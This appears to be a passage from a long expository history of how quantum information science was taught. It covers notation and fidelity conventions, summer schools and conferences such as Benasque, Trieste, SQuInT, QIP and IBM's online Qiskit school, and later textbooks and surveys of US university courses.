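(1, 0; 0, 0) and (½, ½; ½, ½),

writing each matrix row by row. The difference is (½, −½; −½, −½), which has eigenvalues of 0.707 and −0.707. The trace distance is therefore 0.707, and Bob's best chance is 0.854.

If Bob measures whether the qubit is 0 or 1, he is right only 75% of the time. The two states can be drawn as arrows 45° apart, and a measurement as a pair of perpendicular axes. The best pair sits symmetrically around the arrows, with each axis 22.5° from the state it stands for. Bob is then right with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 85.4% of the time.

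Suppose Bob receives a qubit that is equally likely to be in the state |0⟩ or in an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. He may answer "don't know", but he must never misidentify the state. He can measure in the 0/1 basis and answer "the superposition" only when he gets 1, which |0⟩ never gives. This identifies the state a quarter of the time. A general measurement with three outcomes ("|0⟩", "the superposition" and "don't know") raises that to 29%, still without error. A projective measurement of one qubit has at most two outcomes, so a student who had learned only projective measurement would not think to look for one with three.

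### How conventions were settled

John Preskill recalls on Quantum Frontiers that when he was young, physicists called qubits "two-level quantum systems". In the acknowledgements of his 1995 paper on the qubit, Benjamin Schumacher wrote that the word began as a joke in a conversation with the physicist William Wootters, and then gave Schumacher the idea for the paper. In it, he made the qubit a unit of information as well as a kind of object by working out the smallest number of qubits into which quantum states can be compressed and still be recovered almost perfectly. This result is the quantum version of a theorem of Shannon's.

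Mermin thought the spelling "qubit" preposterous. He complained that it respects the English rule that q needs a u but breaks the equally strong rule that qu needs a vowel after it. He wanted "Qbit", by analogy with Dirac's q-numbers, and "Cbit" for the ordinary bit. He capitalized the first letter because "multi-Qbit" is easier to read than "multi-q-bit". A more serious reason for the new terms was that people use "bit" both for an abstract 0 or 1 and for the physical thing that stores it, and "Cbit" would have kept these apart.

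David Mermin argued for the spelling "Qbit", but by then "qubit" had been in print for at least six years, and he thought his chances were slim. In 2015 Preskill told him, "Give it up, David, you lost." Mermin had the better argument about spelling, but no one was going to relearn a word they used every day. Physicists also adopted "computational basis" for the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ instead of his "classical basis", although he was probably right that his term is more informative.

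Nielsen and Chuang settled several other questions of notation in two pages at the front of their book, because many symbols had more than one common meaning. In the book, Z|0⟩ = |0⟩ and Z|1⟩ = −|1⟩, so |0⟩ is the +1 eigenstate of Z. Many physicists expected the opposite, because they associate the +1 state with an atom's excited state, and it seems natural to call that state 1. Nielsen and Chuang chose their version to fit the way mathematicians number matrix entries, in which the first column shows what happens to |0⟩ and the second what happens to |1⟩. If a physicist copies a formula for an atom's energy into this notation without changing the sign, |0⟩ becomes the excited state.

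Nielsen and Chuang add that the whole quantum information community already used this convention. Here the book recorded an existing choice, and its popularity then made that choice hard to reverse. They take logarithms to base 2, as in information theory, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 rather than the 0.693 a physicist would get with natural logarithms.

Some oddities survived. H is the Hadamard gate but sometimes also the Hamiltonian, the operator for a system's energy, and readers have to tell from the context. The π/8 gate contains the angle π/4. (Taking out an overall factor, which has no physical effect, leaves π/8 and −π/8 on the diagonal.)

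Mermin defines Y as XZ, which differs from the standard Y by a factor of −i. The factor makes no difference when Y acts on a qubit unconditionally. But in a controlled gate it applies only when the control is 1, so it changes the interference between the control-0 and control-1 cases. A reader who used Mermin's Y in a circuit written for the standard one, or the reverse, would get wrong answers.

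### Two definitions of fidelity

Fidelity measures how close two states are, from 0 for perfectly distinguishable states to 1 for identical ones. It goes back to work that Armin Uhlmann published in 1976 in a journal of mathematical physics. Its definition never became standard. Nielsen and Chuang use

F(ρ, σ) = tr √(√ρ σ √ρ),

as Physics 555 Quantum Technologies' *Fidelity*, a set of course notes, confirms from the 2010 edition. Preskill squares this quantity in the current version of his second chapter, which Preskill dates to July 2015. For |0⟩ and (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the fidelity is 0.707 in the book and 0.5 in the notes. Preskill recommends both texts to his students, so they have to deal with both definitions.

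Nielsen later switched to the squared definition of fidelity, which he, Gilchrist and their colleagues "strongly advocate." If a quantum computer is supposed to give the right answer every time, a suitable squared fidelity between its real and ideal operation gives a lower bound on its probability of success. They wrote that using the unsquared definition would make about as much sense as reporting the square root of that probability. They also suspected that people liked the unsquared version partly because it gives higher numbers.

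Hardware looks better when fidelity is reported unsquared. A qubit that should be in state |0⟩ but has flipped with probability 0.01 has a squared fidelity of 0.99 and an unsquared one of 0.995, so its error looks half as large in the unsquared figure. Someone who compares one laboratory's squared figure with another's unsquared figure may credit the second with an improvement that doesn't exist.

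Mixing the two conventions causes worse errors in formulas. Students of MIT's *Lecture 3* (2020) prove on a problem set that D² + F² = 1 for states without noise, where D is the trace distance and F is the unsquared fidelity. The two states in Bob's game satisfy this, since 0.707² + 0.707² = 1. But a reader who uses Preskill's squared value of 0.5 for F gets a trace distance of 0.866 and concludes that Bob can guess correctly 93% of the time, which no measurement can achieve.

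For noisy states, MIT students learn the inequalities 1 − F ≤ D ≤ √(1 − F²), again with F unsquared. For example, suppose two sources emit the same state 90% of the time, but otherwise one emits a state B and the other a state C, and all three states are perfectly distinguishable. The trace distance D between the sources is 0.1 and the unsquared fidelity F is 0.9, which satisfies both inequalities. Using the squared fidelity, 0.81, in the first inequality would give a trace distance of at least 0.19, almost twice the true value.

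Despite Nielsen's change of mind, the 2010 edition of the book kept the old definition of fidelity. The *Fidelity* function in QETLAB, a software toolbox for quantum information, also computes it without the square. IBM uses the same definition in its online course, and tells students that neither definition is right or wrong but that they must always check which one an author means.

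## Summer schools and recurring workshops

At a summer school, students could ask the lecturer about discrepancies they otherwise had to work out alone, such as why Preskill's notes and Nielsen and Chuang's textbook gave different numbers for fidelity. In the 1990s, so few people knew the subject well enough to teach it that the lecturer had often proved the result a student was asking about.

Physicists and computer scientists also had little occasion to meet. *Quantum Information Conferences and Workshops*, a calendar from IQST, a University of Calgary institute, lists for 1998 the big conferences on lasers and quantum electronics as well as STOC, the computing conference that had turned down Simon's paper. Probably few people went to both STOC and the physics conferences.

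Researchers in quantum information therefore set up their own meetings, for two purposes. Lecturers at schools teach students established results in a planned order, while researchers at working meetings discuss unsolved problems. The names don't reliably distinguish the two, since organisers have called some schools workshops, and several long-running series combine teaching with research discussion.

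### Turin

In 1996, two years after he began moving from particle theory to quantum information, John Preskill attended a summer school in Turin and met people whose papers he had been reading. He recalls on Quantum Frontiers that the physicist Samuel Braunstein had told him Benjamin Schumacher was a good talker, and that Braunstein was right. Asher Peres, who had studied the three-qubit code in 1985, asked Preskill whether there was someone with a similar name in particle theory, and Preskill admitted that he was that person.

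Peres then told Preskill in confidence that he studied entanglement because he thought it might be important in quantum gravity. This was relevant to Preskill, who had come to the subject from black holes, and he could hardly have learned it from Peres's papers. A few years later Schumacher spent a sabbatical year at Caltech, though Preskill does not say whether the Turin meeting led to it.

The Turin school of 12–23 July 1999 also produced a teaching text, *Quantum computation and quantum information theory* (Macchiavello, Palma and Zeilinger, 2000), a 517-page collection of reprinted research papers with introductory notes. Three specialists had chosen the papers, so students knew where to start. Students also got practice in reading research papers, which a textbook could not give them.

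### Benasque

In 1994, Pedro Pascual and two other Spanish physicists founded a summer physics centre in Benasque, a small town in the Pyrenees. The centre's own history, *Memoria del Centro de Ciencias de Benasque* (2005), explains that the usual conference in Spain lasted about a week and had so many talks a day that nobody had time to work or have discussions. The founders wanted a centre like the one in Aspen, Colorado. They looked for a place small enough that participants would not scatter and pleasant enough for them to bring their families.

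Artur Ekert and Ignacio Cirac introduced quantum information there with a three-week meeting in July 1998. The centre preferred to pair two groups with a common interest, so Ekert coordinated a group on quantum computing, cryptography and communication, and Cirac coordinated one on quantum optics and atomic physics. In 2000 they divided the subject into theory and experiment instead, and by 2003 they had dropped the division and called the whole meeting "Quantum Information".

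The 1998 session drew 68 people from 17 countries. Most were physicists, including Charles Bennett, Carl Caves, Daniel Gottesman, Andrew Steane, Peter Zoller and Anton Zeilinger, but the computer scientists Umesh Vazirani, Richard Cleve and Harry Buhrman also attended. Michael Nielsen was among the 74 people who came in 2000, and attendance was 88 in 2003 and 81 in 2005. The centre's guideline for such meetings was 50 to 60 people.

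According to the lists of names, 30 of the 74 people at the 2000 meeting had also been there in 1998, so many of them were continuing conversations with people they already knew. By 2005, only 12 of the 81 were from the original group, though the meeting had kept its format.

Under the Benasque centre's rules, participants had to be trained scientists, with some postdocs and, only in exceptional cases, graduate students. The coordinators decided which applications to accept. The announcement for the 2005 session, Benasque Science Center's *Quantum Information* (2005), offers desks, computers and a low number of seminars. Benasque Science Center's *Quantum Information* (2009) also limits the number of talks so that people can "interact at will".

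The first session cost the centre 7.1 million pesetas (about €43,000), or roughly €630 per participant. Just over half of the total went to the participants. The main sponsor was the electricity company Iberdrola. By 2009 the organisers could not offer grants, so participants needed a salary or a research budget that would cover three weeks away.

Cirac and Ekert kept the meeting going for at least 27 years. They were still organising the Benasque Science Center's *Quantum Information* in 2023 (18 June to 8 July) and 2025 (15 June to 4 July). The town has also hosted a *Benasque summer school on hands-on quantum computing*, advertised as offering introductory lectures and time on real quantum computers.

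### What a working meeting produced

It is hard to know what came out of the three weeks of conversation in the Pyrenees, but a similar programme at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, which ran from May to August 1999, is better documented. The organisers' report, *Complexity, Computation and the Physics of Information* by Knight, Solovay and colleagues, describes a workshop of about 100 researchers in the second week, where doctoral students and young postdocs presented results alongside the leaders of the field. A substantial fraction of the talks covered work that had appeared neither in a journal nor on the preprint archive, so participants heard about it before researchers who relied on quant-ph.

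Nielsen reported one of the main results, a test for whether Alice and Bob can convert one shared entangled state into another when each can act only on their own half and they can communicate only by phone. Nielsen writes each state as a sum of matching terms, such as √0.6|00⟩ + √0.4|11⟩, and lists the squared coefficients (here 0.6 and 0.4) from largest to smallest. The conversion is certain to work exactly when no running total for the original state is larger than the corresponding total for the new one.

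For example, the conversion fails if the old state has weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and the new one has weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The running totals are 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for the old state, and 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1 for the new one. The old state's second total, 0.8, is more than the new state's, 0.75.

Martin Plenio, from London, showed the workshop that entanglement can act as a catalyst. In this example, Alice and Bob can borrow a second entangled pair with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the lists gives

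0.24, 0.24, 0.16, 0.16, 0.06, 0.06, 0.04, 0.04 for the old state, and

0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0, 0 for the new one.

With the borrowed pair, every running total passes the test, so Alice and Bob can make the conversion and return the pair unchanged. Researchers at the workshop could hear both the rule and a way around its limits a year before the textbook came out with a section on such conversions.

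Knight and colleagues, reporting on their own programme, oversell it in places. They call it the first major workshop in the area, although meetings in Turin and Benasque had come earlier. Their claim that it led to new work is more credible, because several preprints acknowledge the workshop. European participants also used the time to plan joint applications to the European Union, which had committed €16 million to the field.

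### What two Italian schools taught

The Italian Physical Society has long run the Enrico Fermi schools at Varenna, on Lake Como. One of them covered the experimental side of quantum information, to which Nielsen and Chuang gave only one chapter. In the preface to the proceedings, *Experimental Quantum Computation and Information*, De Martini and Monroe count 12 lecturers, 13 seminar speakers and 49 students from 11 countries. The lectures included quantum optics, atomic and molecular physics, physical chemistry and condensed matter. De Martini and Monroe admit that this was a lot to ask of a student, but they thought the technology that would eventually give a working quantum processor was probably still unknown, so it made little sense to train people in only one technology.

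The full timetable survives for a school at Trieste in the early 2000s, the *Workshop on Quantum Information and Quantum Computation*. Its host, the Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP), was set up to support scientists from developing countries. Although called a workshop, it had ten days of lectures, starting with an overview. A typical day had four one-hour lectures, and on four of the days participants gave short talks of their own, 14 in all. The speakers came from places such as Tunis, Kolkata and Hefei as well as London and MIT.

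The table groups the 38 hours of lectures by their titles and compares them with the textbook.

| Subject | Hours at Trieste | Place in Nielsen and Chuang |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | 1 | Chapter 1 |
| Entanglement and Bell's inequality | 5 | parts of Chapters 2 and 12 |
| Teleportation and cloning | 6 | parts of Chapters 1 and 12 |
| Algorithms and discrete mathematics | 6 | mainly Chapters 5 and 6 |
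| Hardware, including atoms and light | 11 | Chapter 7 |
| Cryptography | 1 | part of Chapter 12 |
| Geometric, topological and spin-network methods | 6 | no chapter |
| Quantum information in space and time | 2 | no chapter |
| Circuits, noise, distance measures, error correction, entropy | none by title | Chapters 4, 8, 9, 10 and 11 |

The last row accounts for 220 of the textbook's 607 pages. Some lecturers must have used circuits or mentioned noise, but no lecture had error correction in its title. Nielsen and Chuang, by contrast, made error correction the main focus of their one-semester course on computation. A student who learned the subject only at Trieste would have had a serious gap in their knowledge.

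The school covered newer hardware than Nielsen and Chuang's textbook, since organisers could add a topic by inviting one more speaker. Carlo Cosmelli, from Rome, lectured for two hours on superconducting qubits, which had no section in the book, and two participants with ties to the Japanese company NTT reported experiments on them.

But the choice of topics also depended on whom the organisers knew. ICTP lists the organisers as GianCarlo Ghirardi and Mario Rasetti. Ghirardi worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics, which probably explains the five hours on entanglement and Bell. Paolo Zanardi, from Rasetti's institute in Turin, had two hours for holonomic computing, an attractive idea but one that beginners needed less than error correction. In this method, one makes a gate by steering a system's settings around a closed loop, and the result depends on the loop's shape, not on the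 speed.

No single school could define the field's standard material, but its notes could reach people who had not attended. The Trieste timetable links to lecture notes for 17 of the 38 hours, and the Varenna and Turin schools each produced a printed volume. Les Houches, a physics school in the French Alps, also published the lectures from its 2003 session on quantum information. In Canada, a national summer school moved between universities. The University of Waterloo runs USEQIP, a school for undergraduates that includes laboratory work.

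### A regional network in the American Southwest

Southwest Quantum Information and Technology (SQuInT) combined a research meeting with training. In *SQuInTing in the Southwest* (2016), its founder, the New Mexico physicist Ivan Deutsch, traces it to a small workshop he organised in 1997 on controlling the motion of atoms. The physicists there had lasers and traps, and one participant, Herschel Rabitz, worked on optimal control, a set of methods mostly from physical chemistry and nuclear magnetic resonance. The others began to see that they could use these methods on single atoms.

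The group met again in 1998 and decided to widen its subject to quantum information. Isaac Chuang, who was then at IBM's Almaden laboratory and writing the textbook with Nielsen, called a planning meeting there that December, which Caves, Cleve and Preskill attended. The first workshop followed in 1999 at the Holiday Inn Mountain View, a budget hotel in Albuquerque. David Wineland chaired the opening session, and Serge Haroche, with whom he later shared a Nobel Prize, spoke in it.

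SQuInT's two stated aims were to train students and to build a network across disciplines. Students and postdocs gave talks in the same programme as senior researchers, and the organisers of the 2024 workshop still describe that mixture as a strong tradition (SQuInT, 2024). Some sessions also included teaching. SQuInT's *Program* (2006) lists an invited tutorial by Preskill on topological quantum computation, followed by two research talks, one of them on making the cluster-state computer tolerate faults. Students could learn the background and hear about current research that used it on the same day.

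Students also organised summer retreats. SQuInT lists four, the last three in Santa Fe in 2001, Asilomar, California, in 2003, and Los Angeles in 2005. Deutsch writes that the retreats essentially served as summer schools, because there were few courses in the subject. SQuInT lists none after 2005, perhaps because students needed them less once more universities taught the subject.

The main workshop kept growing, from more than 75 participants at the fourth meeting, in 2002, to more than 200 in Berkeley in 2015. It has met nearly every year since 1999, usually for three days. Three days are much easier to fit around teaching or a laboratory schedule than three weeks in the Pyrenees, but they leave less time to start joint work.

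### From 30 talks in Aarhus to a conference of 1,000

Computer scientists got their own meeting in January 1998, at the University of Aarhus in Denmark. The organisers, from the computer science centre BRICS (1998), noted that most existing events involved a good deal of physics. They wanted one devoted to algorithms, cryptography and information theory, and excluded talks on building hardware. The schedule allowed for six 45-minute talks a day for five days, ending at half past three to leave time for joint work. Invited researchers could stay for as much of January as they liked, and PhD students could apply for a limited number of stipends towards local expenses.

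The physicists attended anyway. QIP (1998) lists Chuang first among the people in the group photograph. The next year's meeting was in Chicago.

The series became QIP, the conference on Quantum Information Processing, and has moved to a new host almost every year. Hosts have included Montreal, Paris, Brisbane, New Delhi and Singapore (QIP, 2015). Nieland (2001), in *Quantum Computing Pioneers in Amsterdam*, reported 150 participants from 24 countries at the fourth meeting. By 2020 there were more than 700, about 300 of them students, according to *Highlights from QIP2020*, an attendee's blog post. The QIP page for the 2026 conference in Riga advertised about 1,000 places.

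At that size, people no longer meet by chance. The 2020 conference had about 350 posters, and the attendee found it hard to pick out those in a particular subfield. QIP publishes no proceedings, and speakers often present work already available elsewhere, so a student who doesn't attend can usually find the results but not the talk that explained them.

The organisers added tutorials as the conference grew, and had a programme of them by 2010, when QIP's *International Workshop on Quantum Information Processing* (2010) met in Zurich. At QIP (2017) in Seattle, four lecturers, including Preskill, taught for two hours each on the weekend before the conference. The Riga meeting again had four tutorials over two days. A newcomer can learn enough about a topic in such a weekend to follow the conference talks on it, but a two-hour tutorial is too short to replace a course.

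Cost limits who can attend these meetings as much as selection does. *7th Seefeld Quantum Information Workshop*, an announcement for a June 2026 meeting in the Austrian Alps, lists a fee of €950 for five nights with most meals. Places were limited, so the organisers urged people to share double rooms. The fee is reasonable for a hotel in the Alps, but travel is extra, and a student whose supervisor has no grant would struggle to pay.

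### IBM's online summer school

Every summer since 2020, IBM has run a free online school named after Qiskit, its software for programming quantum computers. IBM's *A look back at the International Year of Quantum* reports more than 8,000 registrants from 115 countries for 2025, a record and 30% more than the year before. By comparison, the Benasque sessions from 1998 to 2005 had 311 places in total.

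The trade site Quantum Zeitgeist's *Qiskit Global Summer School* (2025) reports over 8,100 registrations and more than 2,700 active participants in the laboratory exercises, about one in three. The second figure is more informative, since registering for a free course takes a minute, and it is still far more people than any physical school could take. The school offered 18 lectures and 17 labs, and the article's headline lists Preskill, David DiVincenzo and Barbara Terhal among the people guiding participants. Beginners with an internet connection could now hear DiVincenzo and Terhal, who had both been at the 2000 Benasque meeting, which was closed to nearly all students.

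The course lasted a little over two weeks. According to IBM's *Qiskit Global Summer School 2025* (2025), it began with the history of quantum mechanics and the basic algorithms, then covered error correction, hardware benchmarks and methods that IBM hopes will soon be useful in the second week. One lab was on the gross code, a recent error-correcting code. No lecture at Trieste was named for error correction, so in that respect the online course was closer to the textbook. But IBM also has a product to promote. Its labs teach Qiskit, and a student would need other sources to compare IBM's approach with, say, trapped ions.

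IBM's *Qiskit Global Summer School 2026* (2026) added a track for beginners, who could skip the advanced labs. To get a certificate, participants had to watch 80% of the core lectures, and those on the advanced track also had to complete the labs. The viewing requirement rewards persistence but doesn't show that participants understood the lectures.

Online students can ask the instructors questions in live sessions and talk to one another on Discord, a chat service. Someone in a town with no quantum physicists can now get help that no summer school used to offer them. But online students are unlikely to have a conversation like the one Preskill had with Peres, who told a near-stranger why he really cared about his subject. In 2026 IBM offered optional workshops on reading research papers and on networking, which students at a small school would learn from the people around them.

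### Do schools change careers?

Nobody seems to have measured how attending one of these meetings affects a career. Organisers have counted participants, countries and talks, and Knight and colleagues noted preprints that acknowledged their workshop, but none of this shows what participants would have done if they had not attended.

Guifré Vidal's case shows how hard it is to tell whether attending Benasque changed a researcher's career. The Benasque lists give Vidal's affiliation as the University of Barcelona in 1998, Innsbruck in 2000 and Caltech in 2003. Cirac, who coordinated half of the 1998 session, was then at Innsbruck. Vidal may have got the Innsbruck position because the two of them had three weeks to talk at Benasque. Or Benasque and Innsbruck may both have chosen Vidal for the same qualities, in which case the meeting made little difference.

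A fair test would compare people who got a place with similar people who didn't. IBM could try this more easily than the older schools, because its course often fills up in less than a week, and those who signed up just in time are probably much like those who were a day late. If IBM kept a waiting list, it could ask both groups a few years later whether they had gone on to study or work in the field.

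## Later textbooks, university courses and what surveys of them show

Students at a summer school have chosen the subject and usually know some of it already, but a university lecturer has to teach whoever enrols. The class may include computer scientists who don't know ket notation and physicists with no experience of counting an algorithm's steps. Nielsen and Chuang wrote one book for all of these students. Many later authors wrote for a single group, so newcomers can now learn the same subject in several ways.

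### Books for different readers

*Classical and Quantum Computation* by Kitaev, Shen and Vyalyi, published in English in 2002, is written for readers comfortable with proofs. It begins with ordinary computers, circuits and the class NP, and introduces quantum mechanics only as the mathematics needed for quantum circuits. Readers don't need to know how qubits are built. The book includes Kitaev's proof that estimating the lowest energy of a quantum system is, in general, one of the hardest problems in the quantum version of NP.

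DiVincenzo had predicted that an easier book than Nielsen and Chuang's would need a different approach and probably different authors. David Mermin wrote one, *Quantum Computer Science* (2007), based on his course for computer scientists. He covers the main algorithms, error correction and some foundations, but not hardware.

Mark Wilde and John Watrous instead wrote textbooks on quantum information theory that don't teach algorithms. Wilde's *Quantum Information Theory* (2013) devotes a whole book to a subject that Nielsen and Chuang had covered in an 80-page chapter, and starts with Shannon's theorems on compressing and sending ordinary data. Watrous's *The Theory of Quantum Information* (2018) is for people who intend to prove their own theorems.

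Free lecture notes are also written for different readers. Andrew Childs's notes on quantum algorithms are for graduate students who have already taken a first course. Umesh Vazirani's come from a Berkeley course that he and the chemist Birgitta Whaley, among others, taught to undergraduates from several departments. Aaronson first taught his undergraduate course in Texas in spring 2017, to about 60 students, most of them in computer science. He assigned Mermin's book, and a student, Paulo Alves, wrote up the lectures.

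| Text | Intended readers | Background needed | Starting point | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitaev, Shen and Vyalyi | mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists | experience with proofs | ordinary computation | hardware, communication |
| Mermin | computer scientists | linear algebra | bits written as vectors | hardware, most of the theory of noise |
| Wilde | graduate students in communication theory | linear algebra, probability | Shannon's theorems | algorithms, hardware |
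| Watrous | graduate students in theory | linear algebra, analysis | mathematical preliminaries | algorithms, hardware |
| Vazirani | undergraduates in several departments | linear algebra | the qubit | most of communication theory |
| Childs | graduate students in algorithms | a first course in the subject | building circuits from basic gates | the basics, hardware |
| Aaronson | undergraduates, mainly in computer science | some linear algebra and algorithms | computability and probability | most of communication theory |

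Aaronson introduces quantum mechanics in his second lecture as a variant of probability theory. The state of a coin is a column of probabilities that add up to 1, and the state of a qubit is a column of amplitudes whose squared sizes add up to 1. Quantum money, key distribution and Bell's inequality come before computing, which begins in lecture 16. Hamiltonians, which physicists use from the start to describe how a system changes, first appear in lecture 25, and hardware first appears in the last of the 29 lectures.

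One reader who knew complexity theory commented that even these notes had too many tangents, and wished for a guide containing only what the algorithms require. Aaronson recommended skipping the tangents.

He warned that the notes might not prepare anyone for research, which he considered the job of a graduate course. Two years later, Aaronson was more encouraging in *Quantum Computing Lecture Notes 2.0*. He called the research frontier so jagged that his undergraduate course already reached it in some places, as it had for his student Ewin Tang. Tang had found an algorithm for ordinary computers that nearly matches a celebrated quantum algorithm for recommending products. To reach the rest of the frontier, Aaronson suggested Nielsen and Chuang and the notes of Preskill, Vazirani and Watrous, among others. Training therefore differs more among beginners than among researchers, who end up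 reading several of the same texts.

### Two ways to introduce measurement

Mermin and Watrous both explain what happens when someone measures a qubit. Suppose the qubit is in the state 0.8|0⟩ + 0.6|1⟩ and someone measures it in the basis consisting of |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

Mermin allows only one kind of measurement, a gate that reads out 0 or 1 with probabilities equal to the squared amplitudes. To measure in a different basis, one applies another gate first. The Hadamard gate turns |+⟩ into |0⟩ and |−⟩ into |1⟩, and it changes the amplitudes here from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.990 and 0.141. The measurement then gives 0, meaning "plus", 98% of the time and 1, meaning "minus", 2%.

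Watrous defines a measurement as a list of matrices, one for each outcome, that have no negative eigenvalues and add up to the identity. Here they are, row by row,

M₊ = (½, ½; ½, ½) and M₋ = (½, −½; −½, ½).

The probability of "plus" is tr(M₊ρ), where ρ is the density operator (0.64, 0.48; 0.48, 0.36). This equals half the sum of the four entries of ρ, which is again 0.98.

Mermin's reader can do this calculation after a few pages. Watrous's reader first has to learn about density operators and positive matrices, but can then describe the three-outcome measurement that includes "don't know" by writing down three matrices. Mermin's reader would have to add a second qubit, apply a gate to the pair and measure both. People who only want to run algorithms seldom need the general definition of measurement, but those who work on communication or noisy detectors need it constantly.

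Physics courses usually take a third approach, in which one measures an operator and the possible results are its eigenvalues. A physicist interviewed by Seifollahi and Singh (2025), in *Preparing students for the quantum information revolution*, left this approach out of a 14-week course so that students from any science or engineering department could take it. The students instead rewrote the state in the measurement basis. The omission caused two problems. Phase estimation, a component of Shor's algorithm, works by finding an eigenvalue, which the course had not covered. And when students asked how a laboratory applies a gate, the answer involved a Hamiltonian.

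### What American courses have in common

University teachers did not settle on a single textbook. In spring 2021, Meyer, Passante and colleagues surveyed the instructors of 28 introductory courses in the United States and interviewed six of them (*The interdisciplinary quantum information classroom*, 2022). The 27 courses that had already run used 14 textbooks. Seven assigned Mermin, six assigned Nielsen and Chuang, and nine had no textbook. Three-quarters of the 28 courses required linear algebra, but 18 required no physics and 19 required no computer science.

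The instructors also disagreed about what the course was for. One, whom the researchers call Albert, taught in a computer science department but cared only that his students learned quantum mechanics. Another, Franz, tried to teach as little physics and mathematics as possible. Ben wanted students to run circuits on a real quantum computer, while Carl thought programming was irrelevant. Meyer and colleagues concluded that no standard introductory course existed.

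*Introductory quantum information science coursework at US institutions* (Meyer, Passante and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, from autumn 2022, that gave a different impression. The researchers wrote to 449 possible instructors and got usable answers about 63 introductory courses. This time they asked which topics each course covered.

| Topic | Share of courses |
|---|---|
| Qubits, entanglement | 100% |
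| Superposition, gates, algorithms | 98% |
| Measurement, circuit diagrams | 97% |
| No-cloning theorem | 95% |
| Teleportation | 81% |
| Bell inequalities | 75% |
| Decoherence and noise | 73% |
| Error-correcting codes | 71% |
| Hardware | 71% |
| Density operators | 68% |
| Complexity classes | 49% |
| Fidelity | 37% |
| Quantum (von Neumann) entropy | 33% |

The researchers took this as evidence that a core curriculum was forming. Undergraduate and graduate courses differed significantly on only three topics: density operators, classical entropy and quantum entropy.

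Both conclusions can be right, since instructors may teach the same topics for different reasons. But the second survey probably overstates the agreement, because the researchers counted a topic as covered even if the instructor only reviewed it or mentioned it without testing it. They also took their list of topics partly from Mermin's book and Nielsen and Chuang's, so they were more likely to ask about material that courses had inherited from those two.

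Even so, the courses largely agree on the basics. Every instructor asked about Dirac notation taught it, and nearly all taught the same half-dozen gates. The courses differ more on the theory of noise. Only 41% of those listed in computer science covered density operators, compared with 83% of the others. Error-correcting codes were included in 86% of physics courses and 52% of the rest. All the computer science courses taught Shor's algorithm, while about a third of the others did not. Graduates of different courses could read each other's circuit diagrams, but some might not understand the standard one-line description of a bit-flip channel.

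Meyer, Goorney and colleagues (2026) report in *Resource Letter QIE-1*, a guide to research on teaching quantum information, that instructors have yet to agree on a standard textbook. The guide still recommends Mermin's book, and Nielsen and Chuang's as a reference for advanced students and researchers.

### Is it too hard for undergraduates?

Several instructors in the 2021 survey found the available textbooks unsuitable. They said that Nielsen and Chuang's book required too much physics for undergraduates and that Mermin's, which he had meant to be easy, was too mathematically dense. One complained that every text he had looked at was either too low level or too high level. The instructor called David wrote his own notes because he was dissatisfied with the textbooks.

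Mathematics caused more difficulty than physics. Of the 27 instructors who had taught their course, 17 reported that students struggled with some part of the mathematics, and 14 of those named linear algebra. Franz's students could multiply large matrices easily but got lost when he wrote the same thing as a tensor product of states. Ordinary linear algebra courses rarely teach the tensor product, and DiVincenzo had complained in 2001 that quantum mechanics textbooks also neglected it.

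Requiring more prerequisites may not help. David found that the amount of quantum mechanics students had taken poorly predicted their performance. Another instructor dropped the linear algebra requirement after finding no statistically significant difference in performance, though he offered optional review sessions. Carl had more success with an intensive review at the start of the course. These are teachers' impressions of their own classes, but they fit Mermin's argument that the subject needs only a small and unusual selection of mathematics, which students can learn as they go.

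Teachers can also expect less of their students. An electrical engineer in Seifollahi and Singh's study wants her undergraduates to understand the Deutsch-Jozsa algorithm completely, but only to know what each component of Shor's algorithm does. Her course requires only linear algebra and uses *Dancing with Qubits*, by Robert Sutor of IBM. She admits that some of the book's proofs lack rigour, but the engineers can read it.

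Newer introductory texts have made the choice easier. *Investigating and improving student understanding of the basics of quantum computing* (2024) describes a course for all science and engineering majors that used Thomas Wong's free textbook, *Introduction to Classical and Quantum Computing*. *From Research to Resources* (2025) describes a course with no prerequisites, first taught in autumn 2021 to six physics students. The students spent two or three weeks on two-level systems and then worked mainly from IBM's online Qiskit textbook. IBM has since retired that version, and teachers who build a course around a company's website may have to rebuild it when the site changes.

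### Theory, hardware and what employers want

The most complete count of American courses comes from Piña, El-Adawy and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Quantum Information Science and Engineering Education*. In summer 2024 they began searching the catalogues of 1,456 institutions, which took more than 600 hours. They found 8,456 courses with "quantum" in the title or description, of which 529 were specifically about quantum information and its technologies. About four in five of these 529 dealt mainly with computing and information, and 70 with building the technology. Only 18 courses of any kind had laboratory experiments relevant to the field.

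Courses also favour circuits over other ways of computing. In the 2022 survey, 97% taught circuit diagrams, but only 29% covered adiabatic computing, which changes a system slowly so that it ends in a state encoding the answer, and 24% covered computing by measurement. There is good reason to favour circuits, because the alternatives can do the same computations with comparable resources and are easier to learn once students know circuits. But this emphasis serves students less well if they go on to work on a machine that computes by measurement.

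Sensing is the most neglected subject. Quantum sensors use atoms, photons or other quantum systems to measure quantities such as gravity and magnetic fields. Meyer and colleagues call sensing arguably the most mature of the quantum technologies, but only 22% of the 63 courses touched on it. For *Analysis of quantum-related courses and textbooks for potential integration of quantum sensing*, Pradeep and Zwickl (2026) searched six undergraduate textbooks for sensing terms. They included Mermin's book but left out Nielsen and Chuang's as too advanced for undergraduates. They dropped "shot noise" and "readout" from their list of terms because neither appeared in any of the six books.

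Teachers have practical reasons for avoiding hardware. One instructor in the 2021 survey said that explaining how real qubits work requires quantum mechanics and condensed matter physics, and is suitable only for final-year students, if at all. There is also no clear frontrunner yet among the different kinds of qubit.

Laboratories need not be expensive, however. The engineer who teaches from Sutor's book spends a little under $4,000 on a kit that demonstrates BB84 key distribution with a pulsed laser instead of single photons. Students exchange a key and watch an eavesdropper scramble it, and she says they remember the material much better. A second electrical engineer built a teaching experiment for about $20,000 in which students control single spins in diamond. He also has students write a short program that simulates an electron spin coupled to a growing number of nuclear spins. Each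 added spin doubles the size of the matrix, and students see the 2ⁿ scaling they have read about when a new laptop runs out of memory at 11 or 12 spins.

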